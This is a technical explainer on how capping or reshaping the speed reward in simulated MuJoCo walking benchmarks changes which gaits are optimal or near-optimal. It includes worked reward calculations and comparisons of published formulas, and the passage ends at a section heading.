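# Changing a task's reward so that several behaviours become optimal, and what else the change teaches an agent

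## Rewards, optimal policies and the simulated walking tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise the total. The designer usually has one behaviour in mind, but several may earn the highest total. In 2020 and 2021, researchers who wanted simulated robots to find many ways of walking capped the reward for speed in some standard benchmark tasks, so that more gaits would earn the maximum. The change takes one line of code, but it is harder to work out how it affects which behaviours are best and what agents learn in training, and doing so requires some vocabulary first.

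### States, policies and returns

At each step the agent receives the state of its environment (for a walking robot, roughly the angles and velocities of its joints) and picks an action (the torques at those joints). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the software library that now hosts these tasks, writes the reward function as $R(s, a, s')$, a number that depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or give each action a probability.

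Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, $J(\pi)$. An optimal policy is one that maximises $J(\pi)$, and many policies can share the same maximum value.

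In a small maze, for example, one corridor leads left from the entrance and another leads right, and each reaches the exit in four steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 on the step that takes it out and 0 on every other step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, both routes give a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so always going left and always going right are both optimal. Choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. If $\gamma$ were 1, an agent that wandered back and forth before leaving would also earn 1, and every policy that is sure to get out eventually would be optimal.

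Now lengthen the right-hand corridor to five steps. Its return drops to $0.9^4 = 0.656$, and going left is the only optimal choice. The right-hand route is still a perfectly serviceable way out, and the usual way to keep it in view is to allow a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. The near-optimal set contains every policy whose return falls short of the best by no more than that:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon\}$$

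where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. The right-hand route falls short by 0.073, so a tolerance of 0.1 lets it in and a tolerance of 0.05 keeps it out. (The fair coin-flipper loses only half as much on average and gets in at 0.05, although half of its runs take the excluded route. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, avoid this oddity by admitting only deterministic policies to their version of the set.) The tolerance is in the same units as the reward. Multiply every reward by ten and the two routes are 0.73 apart, with no change in what either agent does, so a value of $\varepsilon$ means little until one knows the size of the rewards.

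### Five bodies and their rewards

*OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a collection of tasks with a common interface, so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same problems. Gymnasium is its maintained successor. Eleven of Gymnasium's tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move under torques and contact forces. The walking experiments use five of these tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

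Hopper is the simplest. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a flat, one-legged figure made of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three hinges between them. An action is three torques, each between −1 and 1. The reward at each step is

$$r = v + 1 - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the forward speed of the torso in metres per second and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared torques. The constant 1 is the survival bonus, which the hopper earns on every step on which it has not fallen, and the last term is the control cost, a penalty for large motor commands. The hopper counts as fallen when its torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. That ends the episode. Otherwise the episode runs for 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, eight seconds in all.

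The three terms differ greatly in size. A hopper that stands still for the whole eight seconds earns almost 1,000 points, all of it survival bonus. One that averages a metre per second earns about 2,000. The page lists a "reward threshold" of 3,800, which a hopper that never falls would reach at about 2.8 metres per second. Running all three motors at full torque on every step incurs a control cost of three points per episode.

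Suppose the best hopper moves at 2.8 metres per second and rewards are not discounted. By these figures, a tolerance of 100 points allows a hopper to be 0.1 metres per second slower throughout, or to match the best until it falls about 26 steps before the end.

The survival bonus affects which policy is best because a fall ends the episode. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, where the episode ends because of the state the body has reached, from truncation, where time runs out. The training algorithm values the future at zero after termination, since there is nothing more to earn, but after truncation it uses an estimate of what the agent would have earned. A hopper that falls therefore loses all the speed reward and bonuses it could still have collected. If no episode could end early and every step carried the bonus, every policy would receive the same extra amount, and the bonus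 would not change which one is best.

The other four bodies use variations on the same formula:

| Body | Form | Motors | Speed weight | Survival bonus | Control cost weight | Largest control cost per step | Episode ends early when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | torso too low or tilted |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | torso too low, too high or tilted |
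| HalfCheetah | flat, one front and one back leg | 6 | 1 | none | 0.1 | 0.6 | never |
| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | torso too low or too high |
| Humanoid | three-dimensional, arms and legs | 17 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | torso too low or too high |

Walker2d is essentially the hopper with a second leg. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* lists the same reward terms at the same weights but allows far more tilt (up to one radian). HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, its episodes cannot end early, so a cheetah that lands on its back carries on from there. Farama Foundation's *Ant* and *Humanoid* add a contact cost, which penalises hard impacts. The control cost is negligible for Hopper and Walker2d but can be large for Ant, where running all eight motors at full torque is penalised as much per step as moving at four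 metres per second is rewarded.

The "original reward" differs between versions of these tasks, so anyone quoting it has to name the version. Before v5, the current release, a bug gave Hopper its survival bonus even on the step when it fell, which adds one point per episode under the default settings. In v4, another bug kept Humanoid's contact cost at zero, and Ant left that cost out unless the user switched it on. Papers also differ in the weights they report. *Discovering Diverse Solutions in Deep Reinforcement Learning by Maximizing State-Action-Based Mutual Information* (Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama, 2021) gives the original Humanoid a speed weight of 0.25, while the current documentation has 1.25. The two may well be equivalent, because the simulator takes five physics steps for each action, and dividing the distance covered by the length of one step instead of all five makes the speed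 look five times larger. No such conversion explains the paper's control cost weight for Ant, which is 0.1 where the documentation has 0.5. That difference would matter little if the reward mainly favoured speed, but it matters more once speed no longer separates the gaits.

### Why anyone wanted several solutions

Ordinary training teaches an agent one gait, and Osa and colleagues point out that when several are equally good, chance determines which one it learns. This causes no problems until the environment changes. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a forest with several paths through it. An ordinary agent may learn only the shortest path and fail when something blocks it. A person who has walked the forest also remembers the longer ones. Similarly, in the five-step maze, an agent that still knows the right-hand route can get out after the left-hand one is blocked.

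For walking robots, the equivalent of the blocked path is an obstacle on the track, an outside force on a joint, or motors that stop working. Osa and colleagues shorten the lower part of one leg. A walker that has also learned to hop on its good leg can do that instead. Kumar and colleagues propose a procedure in which the agent tries each of its stored behaviours for one episode in the changed environment and keeps whichever earns the most reward, so it doesn't need to diagnose the fault.

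A designer can also prepare an agent for change by varying the training environment by hand, but has to guess in advance which variations will matter and may be unable to make them outside a simulator. Training against an adversary, a second program that learns to disturb the agent, removes the guessing. Kumar and colleagues object that such training can be brittle and overly pessimistic, and can reduce performance on the original task. Learning a collection of different gaits requires only one training environment.

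Learning several gaits protects an agent against only some changes. For Kumar and colleagues' argument to apply, the best policy for the changed environment must have been near-optimal in the original one, and it must move the body in exactly the same way in both. An obstacle that one route avoids meets the second condition, and so does a dead motor that some good gait never used. A shorter shin presumably meets it only roughly, since it alters the body's weight and balance whatever the gait. A floor that became slippery everywhere would spoil every gait the agent had learned.

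Osa and colleagues also mention that a user can choose the gait they like from a range, even when there is no damage. This is useful because it is difficult to write a reward by hand that produces a particular style, such as hopping with the lower knee bent.

The original rewards grow with speed without limit, so a gait half a metre per second slower than the best loses about 500 points over a full Hopper episode, even if it would work well as a backup. With a modest tolerance, the near-optimal set therefore contains only gaits nearly as fast as the fastest. The capped rewards avoid this by giving nothing extra for going faster than a set speed.

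### The written reward, the intended behaviour and the learned behaviour

A task's written reward, intended behaviour and learned behaviour are different things. The written reward is the formula with its constants, as the code computes it. The intended behaviour is what the designer wants the agent to do, whether or not the formula rewards it. The learned behaviour is what the policy does after training.

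Even in the unmodified benchmarks, the stated goal and the reward differ. The Farama Foundation states Hopper's goal as making hops that move forward, but no term in the reward measures hopping. If the foot could shuffle along at the same speed with the same torques, it would earn just as much. For Humanoid, the Farama Foundation gives the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The reward gives 5 points for each step spent upright and 1.25 for each metre per second of forward speed, so staying upright for a step earns as much as moving at four metres per second. The stated goal doesn't specify this ratio, so someone had to choose it.

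The learned behaviour depends on more than the reward. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, describe a learned policy as the product of the environment and the training algorithm. The environment choices they list as important include the starting positions, the information in the state, how often the agent acts, when episodes end and how strong the motors are. They come to the subject from computer animation, where somebody has to translate a design intent into an environment. A researcher who downloads a benchmark gets an environment where these choices have already been made, and may never notice them. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, for example, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, a difference that the Farama Foundation removed in version 5. The reward formula does not include friction, so a limp in an agent trained in those versions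 could come more from this difference than from the reward.

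## Writing the change: caps, plateaus and target speeds

The simplest way to cap the reward for speed is to replace the speed term $v$ with

$$\min(v, v_{\max})$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the cap. A hopper moving more slowly than the cap earns exactly what it earned before. Above the cap, every speed earns the same, so a graph of the reward against speed rises in a straight line and then runs flat, forming a plateau. The survival bonus and the control cost stay as they were unless the designer changes them too.

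Three papers published between 2020 and 2024 present this as the same change, but the earliest paper's formula, taken literally, has no plateau.

### Adding the capped term or replacing the old one

Kumar and colleagues built two of their tasks, Hopper-Velocity and Walker-Velocity, from the standard Hopper and Walker2d. In the main text they describe the task as moving forward "at a particular velocity". In an appendix they set the target velocity at 5 and explain that the new reward adds $\min(v, 5)$ to the original one. The original reward already includes $v$, so for Hopper the literal result is

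$$r = v + \min(v, 5) + 1 - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

This reward has two speed terms and caps only one of them. Up to 5 metres per second, each extra metre per second earns two points per step. Beyond that it earns one point, as in the original benchmark. If the capped term replaces the old one instead, extra speed beyond 5 earns nothing:

| Speed (m/s) | Original, $v$ | Capped term replaces $v$ | Capped term added to $v$ |
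|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Episodes last at most 200 steps. Over a full episode, a walker running at 8 metres per second instead of 5 would gain 600 points if the capped term is added to the old term, and nothing if it replaces the old term. Adding the term therefore keeps the fastest gait optimal. It also leaves the reward gaps between gaits above 5 metres per second the same as in the benchmark and doubles the gaps between gaits below 5, which is the opposite of what someone looking for many solutions would want. Neither formula sets a target speed, since running at 8 always earns at least as much as running at 5.

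Kumar and colleagues' paper doesn't link to any code, and there seems to be no public release, so we can't check whether their capped speed term replaced the original one or was added to it. Their published returns give some evidence, but both possibilities imply believable speeds for a hopper. One of their hopper policies scored 663.9 in the undisturbed environment, or about 3.3 points per step. Subtracting the survival bonus and ignoring the tiny control cost leaves 2.3 points per step for speed. The hopper therefore averaged 2.3 metres per second if the capped term replaced the old one, or only 1.2 if it was added, because each metre per second then earned points twice.

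The obstacle tests help show whether the capped term replaced the old one or was added to it. Kumar and colleagues put an obstacle 2.5 metres from the starting point, and an episode lasts 1.6 seconds at the standard 0.008 seconds per step. In that time the hopper would cover about 3.7 metres if the term was replaced, but only 1.9 metres if the capped term was added. Obstacles 0.3 or more in height cut this policy's return to between 514 and 536, so the hopper presumably ran into them, which favours replacement. This is not proof, because the estimate assumes the standard step length and a hopper that stayed up for the whole undisturbed episode, and it ignores the obstacle's width and the foot's reach.

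The same arithmetic suggests that the cap hardly mattered in these experiments. The best walker policy scored 894.2. If it stayed upright throughout, its average speed was 3.5 metres per second with replacement or 1.7 with addition, both well below the cap of 5. The agents may have exceeded the cap for a few steps at a time, but they probably spent most of each episode below it, where going faster still increased the reward. If so, the room for different gaits came mainly from the tolerance that Kumar and colleagues allowed, which was 10% of an ordinarily trained agent's return.

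### The caps in later papers

Osa and colleagues credit the change to Kumar and colleagues and write it clearly as a replacement. In their notation the speed term $(x_t - x_{t-1})/\Delta t$, the distance covered in one step divided by the length of the step, becomes

$$\min\!\left(\frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t},\; v_{\max}\right)$$

They also set much lower caps, which a competent agent can easily reach. Osa and Harada (2024), in *Discovering Multiple Solutions from a Single Task in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the formula for a setting in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out itself. (They credit the formula to a different 2020 paper whose first author is also called Kumar. That paper is about learning from fixed datasets, so this looks like a slip.)

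The table gives the full rewards from the 2022 revision of Osa and colleagues' paper and the caps from all three papers. In the rewards, $f$ is the contact force from the floor.

| Task | Reward per step in Osa and colleagues | Cap in Kumar and colleagues | Cap in Osa and colleagues | Cap in Osa and Harada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $\min(v, 1) + 1 - 0.001\lVert a \rVert^2$ | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Walker2d | $\min(v, 2) + 1 - 0.001\lVert a \rVert^2$ | 5 | 2 | 2 |
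| Humanoid | $0.25\min(v, 4) + 5 - 0.1\lVert a \rVert^2 - \min(5 \times 10^{-6}\lVert f \rVert^2, 10)$ | not used | 4 | not used |
| HalfCheetah | $\min(v, 1)$ | not used | 1 | 2 |
| Ant | $\min(v, 1) + 1 - 0.1\lVert a \rVert^2 - 0.005\lVert f \rVert$ | not used | 1 | 1.5 |

The published results for these tasks agree with the formula. A hopper that never falls can earn at most 2 points per step, or 2,000 over the standard 1,000 steps, and Osa and Harada's best hopper earned 1,962. Their best walker earned 2,860 out of a possible 3,000, and their best ant earned 2,265 out of 2,500.

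Osa and Harada raised the caps for HalfCheetah and Ant without giving a reason. They kept the task names HalfCheetahVel and AntVel, so results under the same name are not comparable between the two papers. Their best cheetah scored 1,869, but the earlier cap allows at most 1,000 points in 1,000 steps.

The HalfCheetah reward differs from the others because Osa and colleagues dropped its control cost as well as capping its speed. In the other tasks, the control cost acts as a tie-breaker between behaviours that the capped term treats as equal. Of two hoppers that both stay above 1 metre per second, the one using smaller torques earns slightly more. The cheetah has no survival bonus either, so its reward is only the capped speed. Two cheetahs that stay above 1 metre per second earn the same reward, even if one runs its motors at full torque throughout.

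For Humanoid, the speed term adds at most 1 point per step, compared with 5 for staying upright. If the paper's Humanoid speeds are five times too large, as the weight of 0.25 suggests, the plateau set by the cap of 4 begins at a true speed of 0.8 metres per second. Osa and colleagues define $\Delta t$ only as the time step size in the simulation, which could mean one physics step or all five.

A cap also changes how much speed matters relative to the other terms. Osa and Harada kept a hopper episode in their expert-level dataset only if it earned at least 1,700 points, 85% of the maximum. A hopper that never falls collects 1,000 points from the survival bonus alone, so it needs only 700 of the 1,000 points available for speed, which it can earn by moving at a steady 0.7 metres per second.

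#### At the cap, or at least at the cap

Osa and colleagues explain that the agent must now walk at the maximum speed $v_{\max}$ with minimal control cost, instead of as fast as possible. The written reward is looser than this intended behaviour because it sets only a minimum speed. A hopper moving at 3 metres per second earns the same for its speed as one moving at 1. Only the control cost could penalise the extra speed, and it is negligible.

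The cap also applies to each step separately, and speed varies within a stride. Suppose a hopper spends half its steps at 0.5 metres per second and half at 1.5. Its average speed is 1, but with a cap of 1 it receives an average speed reward of only 0.75 per step, because it gets 0.5 on the slow steps and 1 on the fast ones. To receive the full reward with the same variation, it would have to average 1.5 metres per second. The reward therefore favours gaits that are either very even or faster on average than the cap. A designer who cares only about average speed could cap the average over a whole stride, but would then have to include that running average in the state so that the reward doesn't depend on something the agent cannot observe.

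Osa and colleagues capped the reward only during training. When they tested their walkers on altered bodies, they used the original Walker2d reward, which has no cap. A walker that had learned to keep to 2 metres per second was therefore scored with a reward that increased with speed.

### Rewards that fall when the agent goes too fast

If a designer wants one particular speed, the reward has to drop above it. The table compares several ways to do this for a target of 5 metres per second, with each reward scaled so that moving at exactly 5 earns 1.

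| Speed (m/s) | No cap | Cap | Target interval | Distance penalty | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.00 |

The uncapped reward suits a race, where faster is always better, while the cap suits a task with a minimum speed where any speed above it is acceptable. Adding the cap is the smallest edit to an existing benchmark, and it leaves the reward for a slow agent unchanged, so early training should go much as before.

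#### A target interval

The DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated control tasks, has a standard tolerance function for this purpose. The agent earns the full reward while a quantity such as speed stays within a chosen interval, and less as it moves away from the interval on either side. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, modelled their reward on the Suite's walking tasks when they trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes. For a target speed $v_t$, the robot earns 1 point at any speed from $v_t$ to $2v_t$. Outside that interval it earns

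$$1 - \frac{d}{2v_t}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearer end of the interval, and it never earns less than 0. The reward reaches zero at $4v_t$ on the fast side and at $-v_t$, walking backwards at the target speed, on the slow side. This follows their description of a linear decay to zero. The formula they print measures $d$ from the lower end in both directions, which would make the reward drop abruptly from 1 to 0.5 just above $2v_t$ and turn negative above $3v_t$. That is presumably a misprint.

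A robot that stands still earns half the maximum under this reward, and the reward increases with forward velocity even when the robot is standing still or moving slowly backwards. At the start of training the real robot mostly shuffled and edged backwards, so a reward of zero for all such motion would not have distinguished better shuffles from worse ones. Smith and colleagues also subtract 0.1 times the square of the turning rate to keep the robot from spinning.

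An interval makes sense when too much speed is dangerous but the exact speed is unimportant. It also tolerates some error in measuring speed. Outdoors, Smith and colleagues relied on the robot's own speed estimator, which consistently read too low. Such an error pushes the robot to go faster than the designer meant, but the interval is wide enough that a large range of true speeds still earns the full reward. If the designer removes the upper limit, the interval becomes a cap again, with the reward scaled to a maximum of 1.

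How the designer measures $v$ can matter as much as the shape of the reward. Smith and colleagues first used forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference, and the robot dived onto its head. As it pitched over, its forward direction pointed towards the ground, so falling counted as fast forward motion. They fixed this by counting only the part of the velocity parallel to the ground.

#### A penalty on distance from the target

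A more direct way to reward a target speed $v^*$ is to subtract the error, $|v - v^*|$. The agent then loses as much reward for being one metre per second too fast as for being one too slow. Kumar and colleagues applied the same idea to position in their third walking task, HalfCheetah-Goal, where the reward at each step is minus the distance to a point 3 metres ahead. A cheetah that overshoots the point loses reward, so its best strategy is to get there quickly and stay.

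With this penalty, an agent that has not yet learned to run can do better by falling over at once if a fall ends the episode. A hopper with a target speed of 5 and the usual survival bonus of 1 gets $-5 + 1 = -4$ on every step it stands still, or −800 over 200 steps. If it falls after 20 steps, it loses only about 80 points. HalfCheetah avoids the problem because its episodes cannot end early.

The remedy is to add the target speed to every step, which gives

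$$v^* - |v - v^*| = \min(v,\; 2v^* - v)$$

Up to the target speed, this reward is identical to a cap at $v^*$. Above the target, it decreases as steeply as it rose, so a hopper moving at twice the target speed gets no more reward than one standing still. With the survival bonus added, the reward is now positive at all speeds between zero and twice the target, and the hopper no longer benefits from falling over.

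A designer would choose this form when the task requires a particular speed, as for a robot that has to keep pace with a person. Many gaits can still tie, since a hop and a two-legged walk at exactly 5 metres per second earn the same reward for speed. But the reward peaks sharply at the target, so speeding up or slowing down within a stride lowers it, which favours smooth gaits.

#### A kernel

A kernel reward replaces the sharp peak with a bell-shaped curve. Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026), in *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, use one of these, alongside a plain speed reward and one adapted from Gymnasium's Ant, to train a simulated four-legged robot with eight hinges. Their kernel is

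$$K(v, \hat v, c) = e^{-c(v - \hat v)^2}$$

where $\hat v$ is the target value and $c$ controls how narrow the curve is. For forward speed they set $\hat v = 0.5$ metres per second and $c = 25$. A robot that is 0.1 metres per second off the target, in either direction, still earns 78% of the speed term. At 0.2 off it earns 37%, and at a full metre per second, twice the target, it earns 0.2%, the same as for standing still. (The kernel column in the table above uses this curve, stretched to fit a target of 5.)

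Small errors therefore reduce the reward only a little, so a gait whose speed varies slightly loses less reward under the kernel than under the distance penalty. But the curve is almost flat far from the target, so a robot gains very little reward by starting to move slowly from rest or by slowing down a bit when it is going much too fast. The designer has to make the curve wide enough to reach the speeds at which an untrained agent moves.

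The kernel is attractive mainly because it makes different requirements easy to combine. Every kernel has a maximum of 1, so its weight is the most it can contribute. Godin-Dubois and colleagues give forward speed a weight of 5/8, and give 1/8 each to kernels for no sideways speed, no vertical speed and a body height of 20 centimetres. A robot that stands still at the right height earns the last three in full, which is about 0.38 points per step out of a possible 1.

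They included the height term to discourage crawling, but unless the printed value of $c$, 0.002, is a misprint, the term cannot do that. A robot whose body is at ground level is only 0.2 metres from the target height, so the kernel equals $e^{-0.00008}$ and the robot keeps more than 99.99% of the height reward.

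## Working out which behaviours the new reward makes optimal

Before training anything, a designer can learn a lot about a capped reward by calculating what a few simple behaviours would earn. The papers that use capped rewards don't include these calculations, but anyone can do them from the published formulas. The calculations below use the rewards that Osa and colleagues give for each body and, except where noted, assume 1,000-step episodes with no discounting.

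For each body, the table lists the most reward it can earn in one step (the ceiling), the reward it earns by standing still, and the reward it loses by running every motor at full torque. The first two figures leave out control and contact costs.

| Body | Ceiling per step | Standing still, per step | Standing as share of ceiling | Cost of full torque, per step | Full torque as share of ceiling |
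|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 0 | 0% | none | 0% |
| Hopper | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.003 | 0.15% |
| Walker2d | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.006 | 0.2% |
| Ant | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Humanoid | 6 | 5 | 83% | 0.27 | 4.5% |

The cap turns these into five rather different tasks, although the same line of code changes in each.

### Behaviours that tie exactly

HalfCheetah is the simplest case, because its capped reward is only $\min(v, 1)$. In a 50-second episode, a cheetah that holds 1 metre per second and one that holds 10 both earn 1,000 points, although the first covers 50 metres and the second covers 500. The higher speed is realistic, since an agent trained on the uncapped task in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) reached an average return of 9,668. Over 1,000 steps, that means a speed between 9.7 and 10.3 metres per second, depending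 on the size of the control cost.

The cheetah doesn't need to be on its feet either, because no term in the formula depends on posture and the episode never ends early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a cheetah that learned to move forward on its back. Irpan guesses that early random movements earned more when the cheetah fell forward than when it stood still, so it learned to fall forward. One strong push may then have turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once every attempt ended upside down, learning to move forward from there would have been easier than learning to get up and run.

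Irpan classes this as a failure of exploration, not a loophole in the reward. Under the uncapped reward, a good runner would have earned far more, but the agent never learned to run. With the reward capped at 1, that explanation no longer applies, because a cheetah that slides on its back at 1 metre per second earns as much as the best runner. Sliding then counts as a solution, and further training can't improve on it. (Irpan doesn't give the upside-down cheetah's speed, which may have been lower.) The Farama Foundation gives the goal as making the cheetah run, but the capped reward doesn't separate running from sliding. Sliding might still be useful to someone who wants a spare gait, since a cheetah that can move on its back can keep going after tipping over.

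For the other bodies, the rules for ending an episode exclude most such behaviour. A hopper cannot crawl, because its episode ends when its torso drops to 0.7 metres. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020), which also looks for several different policies on these benchmarks, keeps the default limits and notes how much they rule out. With the height limit set to zero, one hopper might learn to get up after a fall and another to move along the ground. Which behaviours are optimal therefore depends on the termination rule as well as the reward.

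A term for posture would exclude the sliding cheetah directly. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) defines a walk at 1 metre per second and a run at 4 as separate tasks, and in both it also rewards the agent for staying close to a standing pose. That narrows the set of solutions a great deal, perhaps too much for a designer who wants variety. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) notes that a speed requirement alone admits any gait that can stay near the target speed, and none of its training runs with that requirement produced natural-looking movement. Also requiring the body to move roughly as if it were bouncing on a spring made gaits from different runs more alike.

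#### The start of the episode

Fast and slow cheetahs tie only once they reach the cap. Every cheetah starts almost at rest and earns less than 1 point per step until then. If it accelerates evenly, it loses an average of half a point per step. A cheetah that needs one second, or 20 steps, to reach the cap loses 10 points, which is 1% of the ceiling for the episode. Strictly speaking, then, an optimal cheetah must also make the best possible start, and can choose its gait only after reaching the cap.

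Discounting makes the start more important. Osa and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99, which lowers the maximum score for an episode to about 100 points. The same one-second start now reduces that score by 9.4 points, or about 9%. A clumsy lunge that gains speed quickly could therefore score higher in training than a tidy start, even if the cheetah spends the rest of the episode in whatever position the lunge leaves it.

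### Small terms that break ties

The capped Hopper reward still includes a control cost, so two hoppers that both stay above 1 metre per second earn exactly the same only if they also use the same total squared torque. If we ignore the start, the best gait that stays above the cap is now the one that uses the least torque, instead of the fastest one. The cap may therefore leave only one strictly optimal gait, as the uncapped reward may have done.

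The margin is tiny, though, since even full torque throughout loses only 3 points out of 2,000. A tolerance of 1%, or 20 points, is almost seven times that, so it readmits every gait that the control cost had made suboptimal. It would also admit an agent that moves at a steady 0.98 metres per second, or one that falls ten steps before the end.

A delay in reaching the cap affects the return more than torque does. Each Hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a hopper that takes an extra 0.05 seconds to get there loses about 3 points, as much as the largest possible control cost for the entire episode. The formula rewards using less torque, but so weakly that almost any other difference between two hoppers outweighs it. This incentive would have little effect on a training algorithm that estimates returns from noisy samples.

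In Ant, however, the cap makes ants of different speeds equal but leaves a strong preference for ants that use little torque. With the torque penalty weighted at 0.1, as in Osa and colleagues' paper, running all eight motors at full torque subtracts 0.8 points per step, while the speed term can add at most 1. A 1% tolerance allows a difference of 0.02 points per step, which two ants reach if the sums of their squared torques differ by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 8. The tolerance would have to be about 40% to admit both an ant at full torque and one that uses almost none.

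The control-cost weight of 0.5 in the current documentation could change which behaviour is best under a capped speed. Walking at the cap earns 1 point per step more than standing still, before control costs. At a weight of 0.1, the control cost stays below 1 point even at full torque, so walking is always better if we ignore contact costs. At 0.5, the control cost cancels the gain once the squared torques add up to 2, as they do when all eight motors run at half torque. An ant that needs more torque than that to walk at 1 metre per second earns more by standing still. Under the uncapped reward, it could have offset the extra control cost by running faster.

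The control cost would have been proportionally even larger for HalfCheetah. At its original weight of 0.1, full torque subtracts 0.6 points per step from a reward of at most 1. If Osa and colleagues had kept this cost, a cheetah running at 10 metres per second would probably have scored well below one walking gently, because fast running usually takes large torques. The exact ties therefore depend equally on dropping the control cost and capping the speed term.

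A tie-breaker also has to work in the installed version of the software. In some versions of Humanoid, a bug kept the contact cost at zero, so a humanoid that stamps and one that steps softly would tie on this term. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists the bug among its fixes. When the term works, it can subtract up to 10 points per step, more than the ceiling of 6, so it could easily decide between two gaits that land with different force.

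### Standing still and the tolerance

The cap makes standing still relatively more rewarding, because it lowers the best possible return without changing the survival bonus. A motionless body earns about 26% of the Farama Foundation's reward threshold on the uncapped Hopper, but half the maximum return under a cap of 1 metre per second.

This does not affect the optimal policy, since moving at the cap still earns twice as much as standing, but it does affect which policies count as near-optimal. Kumar and colleagues tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 30% on their cheetah task and settled on 10%. The next table shows the slowest steady speed that different tolerances would allow for a body that never falls, with each tolerance measured from the ceiling and before costs.

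| Body | Cap | Slowest speed at 1% | Slowest speed at 10% | Slowest speed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hopper | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ant | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 1.97 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Humanoid | 4 | 3.76 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

The number for Humanoid is negative because a 20% tolerance admits any humanoid that averages 4.8 points per step, and one that stands still earns 5 before costs. The 0.2-point difference is enough to let it walk backwards at 0.8 metres per second (in the paper's units, which may overstate speeds by a factor of five). A researcher who asked for diverse near-optimal humanoids with this tolerance could get one that walks forwards, one that stands still and one that edges backwards.

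A 10% tolerance is safer if it is measured from the best possible return, because it then requires 5.4 points per step. In practice, nobody knows that return exactly, so Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and measure the tolerance from its score. Suppose this agent learns to walk at only 2.2 metres per second under the cap of 4. It earns 5,550 points, so a 10% tolerance sets the threshold at 4,995, and the motionless humanoid passes again.

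When Osa and colleagues ran Kumar and colleagues' method on the capped Humanoid, it produced different behaviours, but they didn't amount to meaningful walking. A loose tolerance allows this kind of result, but the humanoids may instead have failed to learn. Their return was well below that of Osa and colleagues' own method, so they may never have come close enough to the best return for the tolerance to matter.

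A better yardstick is the gap between the best return and the return from standing still:

$$\varepsilon = 0.2\,(J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{standing}})$$

For Humanoid, the gap is 1 point per step, so this tolerance allows a shortfall of 0.2 points and admits only humanoids that reach at least 80% of the capped speed. The threshold is also 80% for the other four bodies. A tolerance set as a percentage of the whole return isn't consistent in this way, because it depends on constants such as the survival bonus. Adding 5 points to every step of an episode that always runs to full length doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it loosens every percentage tolerance.

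The 83% for Humanoid is calculated with the speed weight of 0.25 that Osa and colleagues print, so it needs recalculating for code that uses a different weight. The current version of Humanoid uses 1.25. With their cap of 4, the speed term can then reach 5 points, which raises the maximum to 10. A standing humanoid earns only half of that, and a 20% tolerance requires a speed of at least 2.4 metres per second.

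#### Two more traps in a percentage

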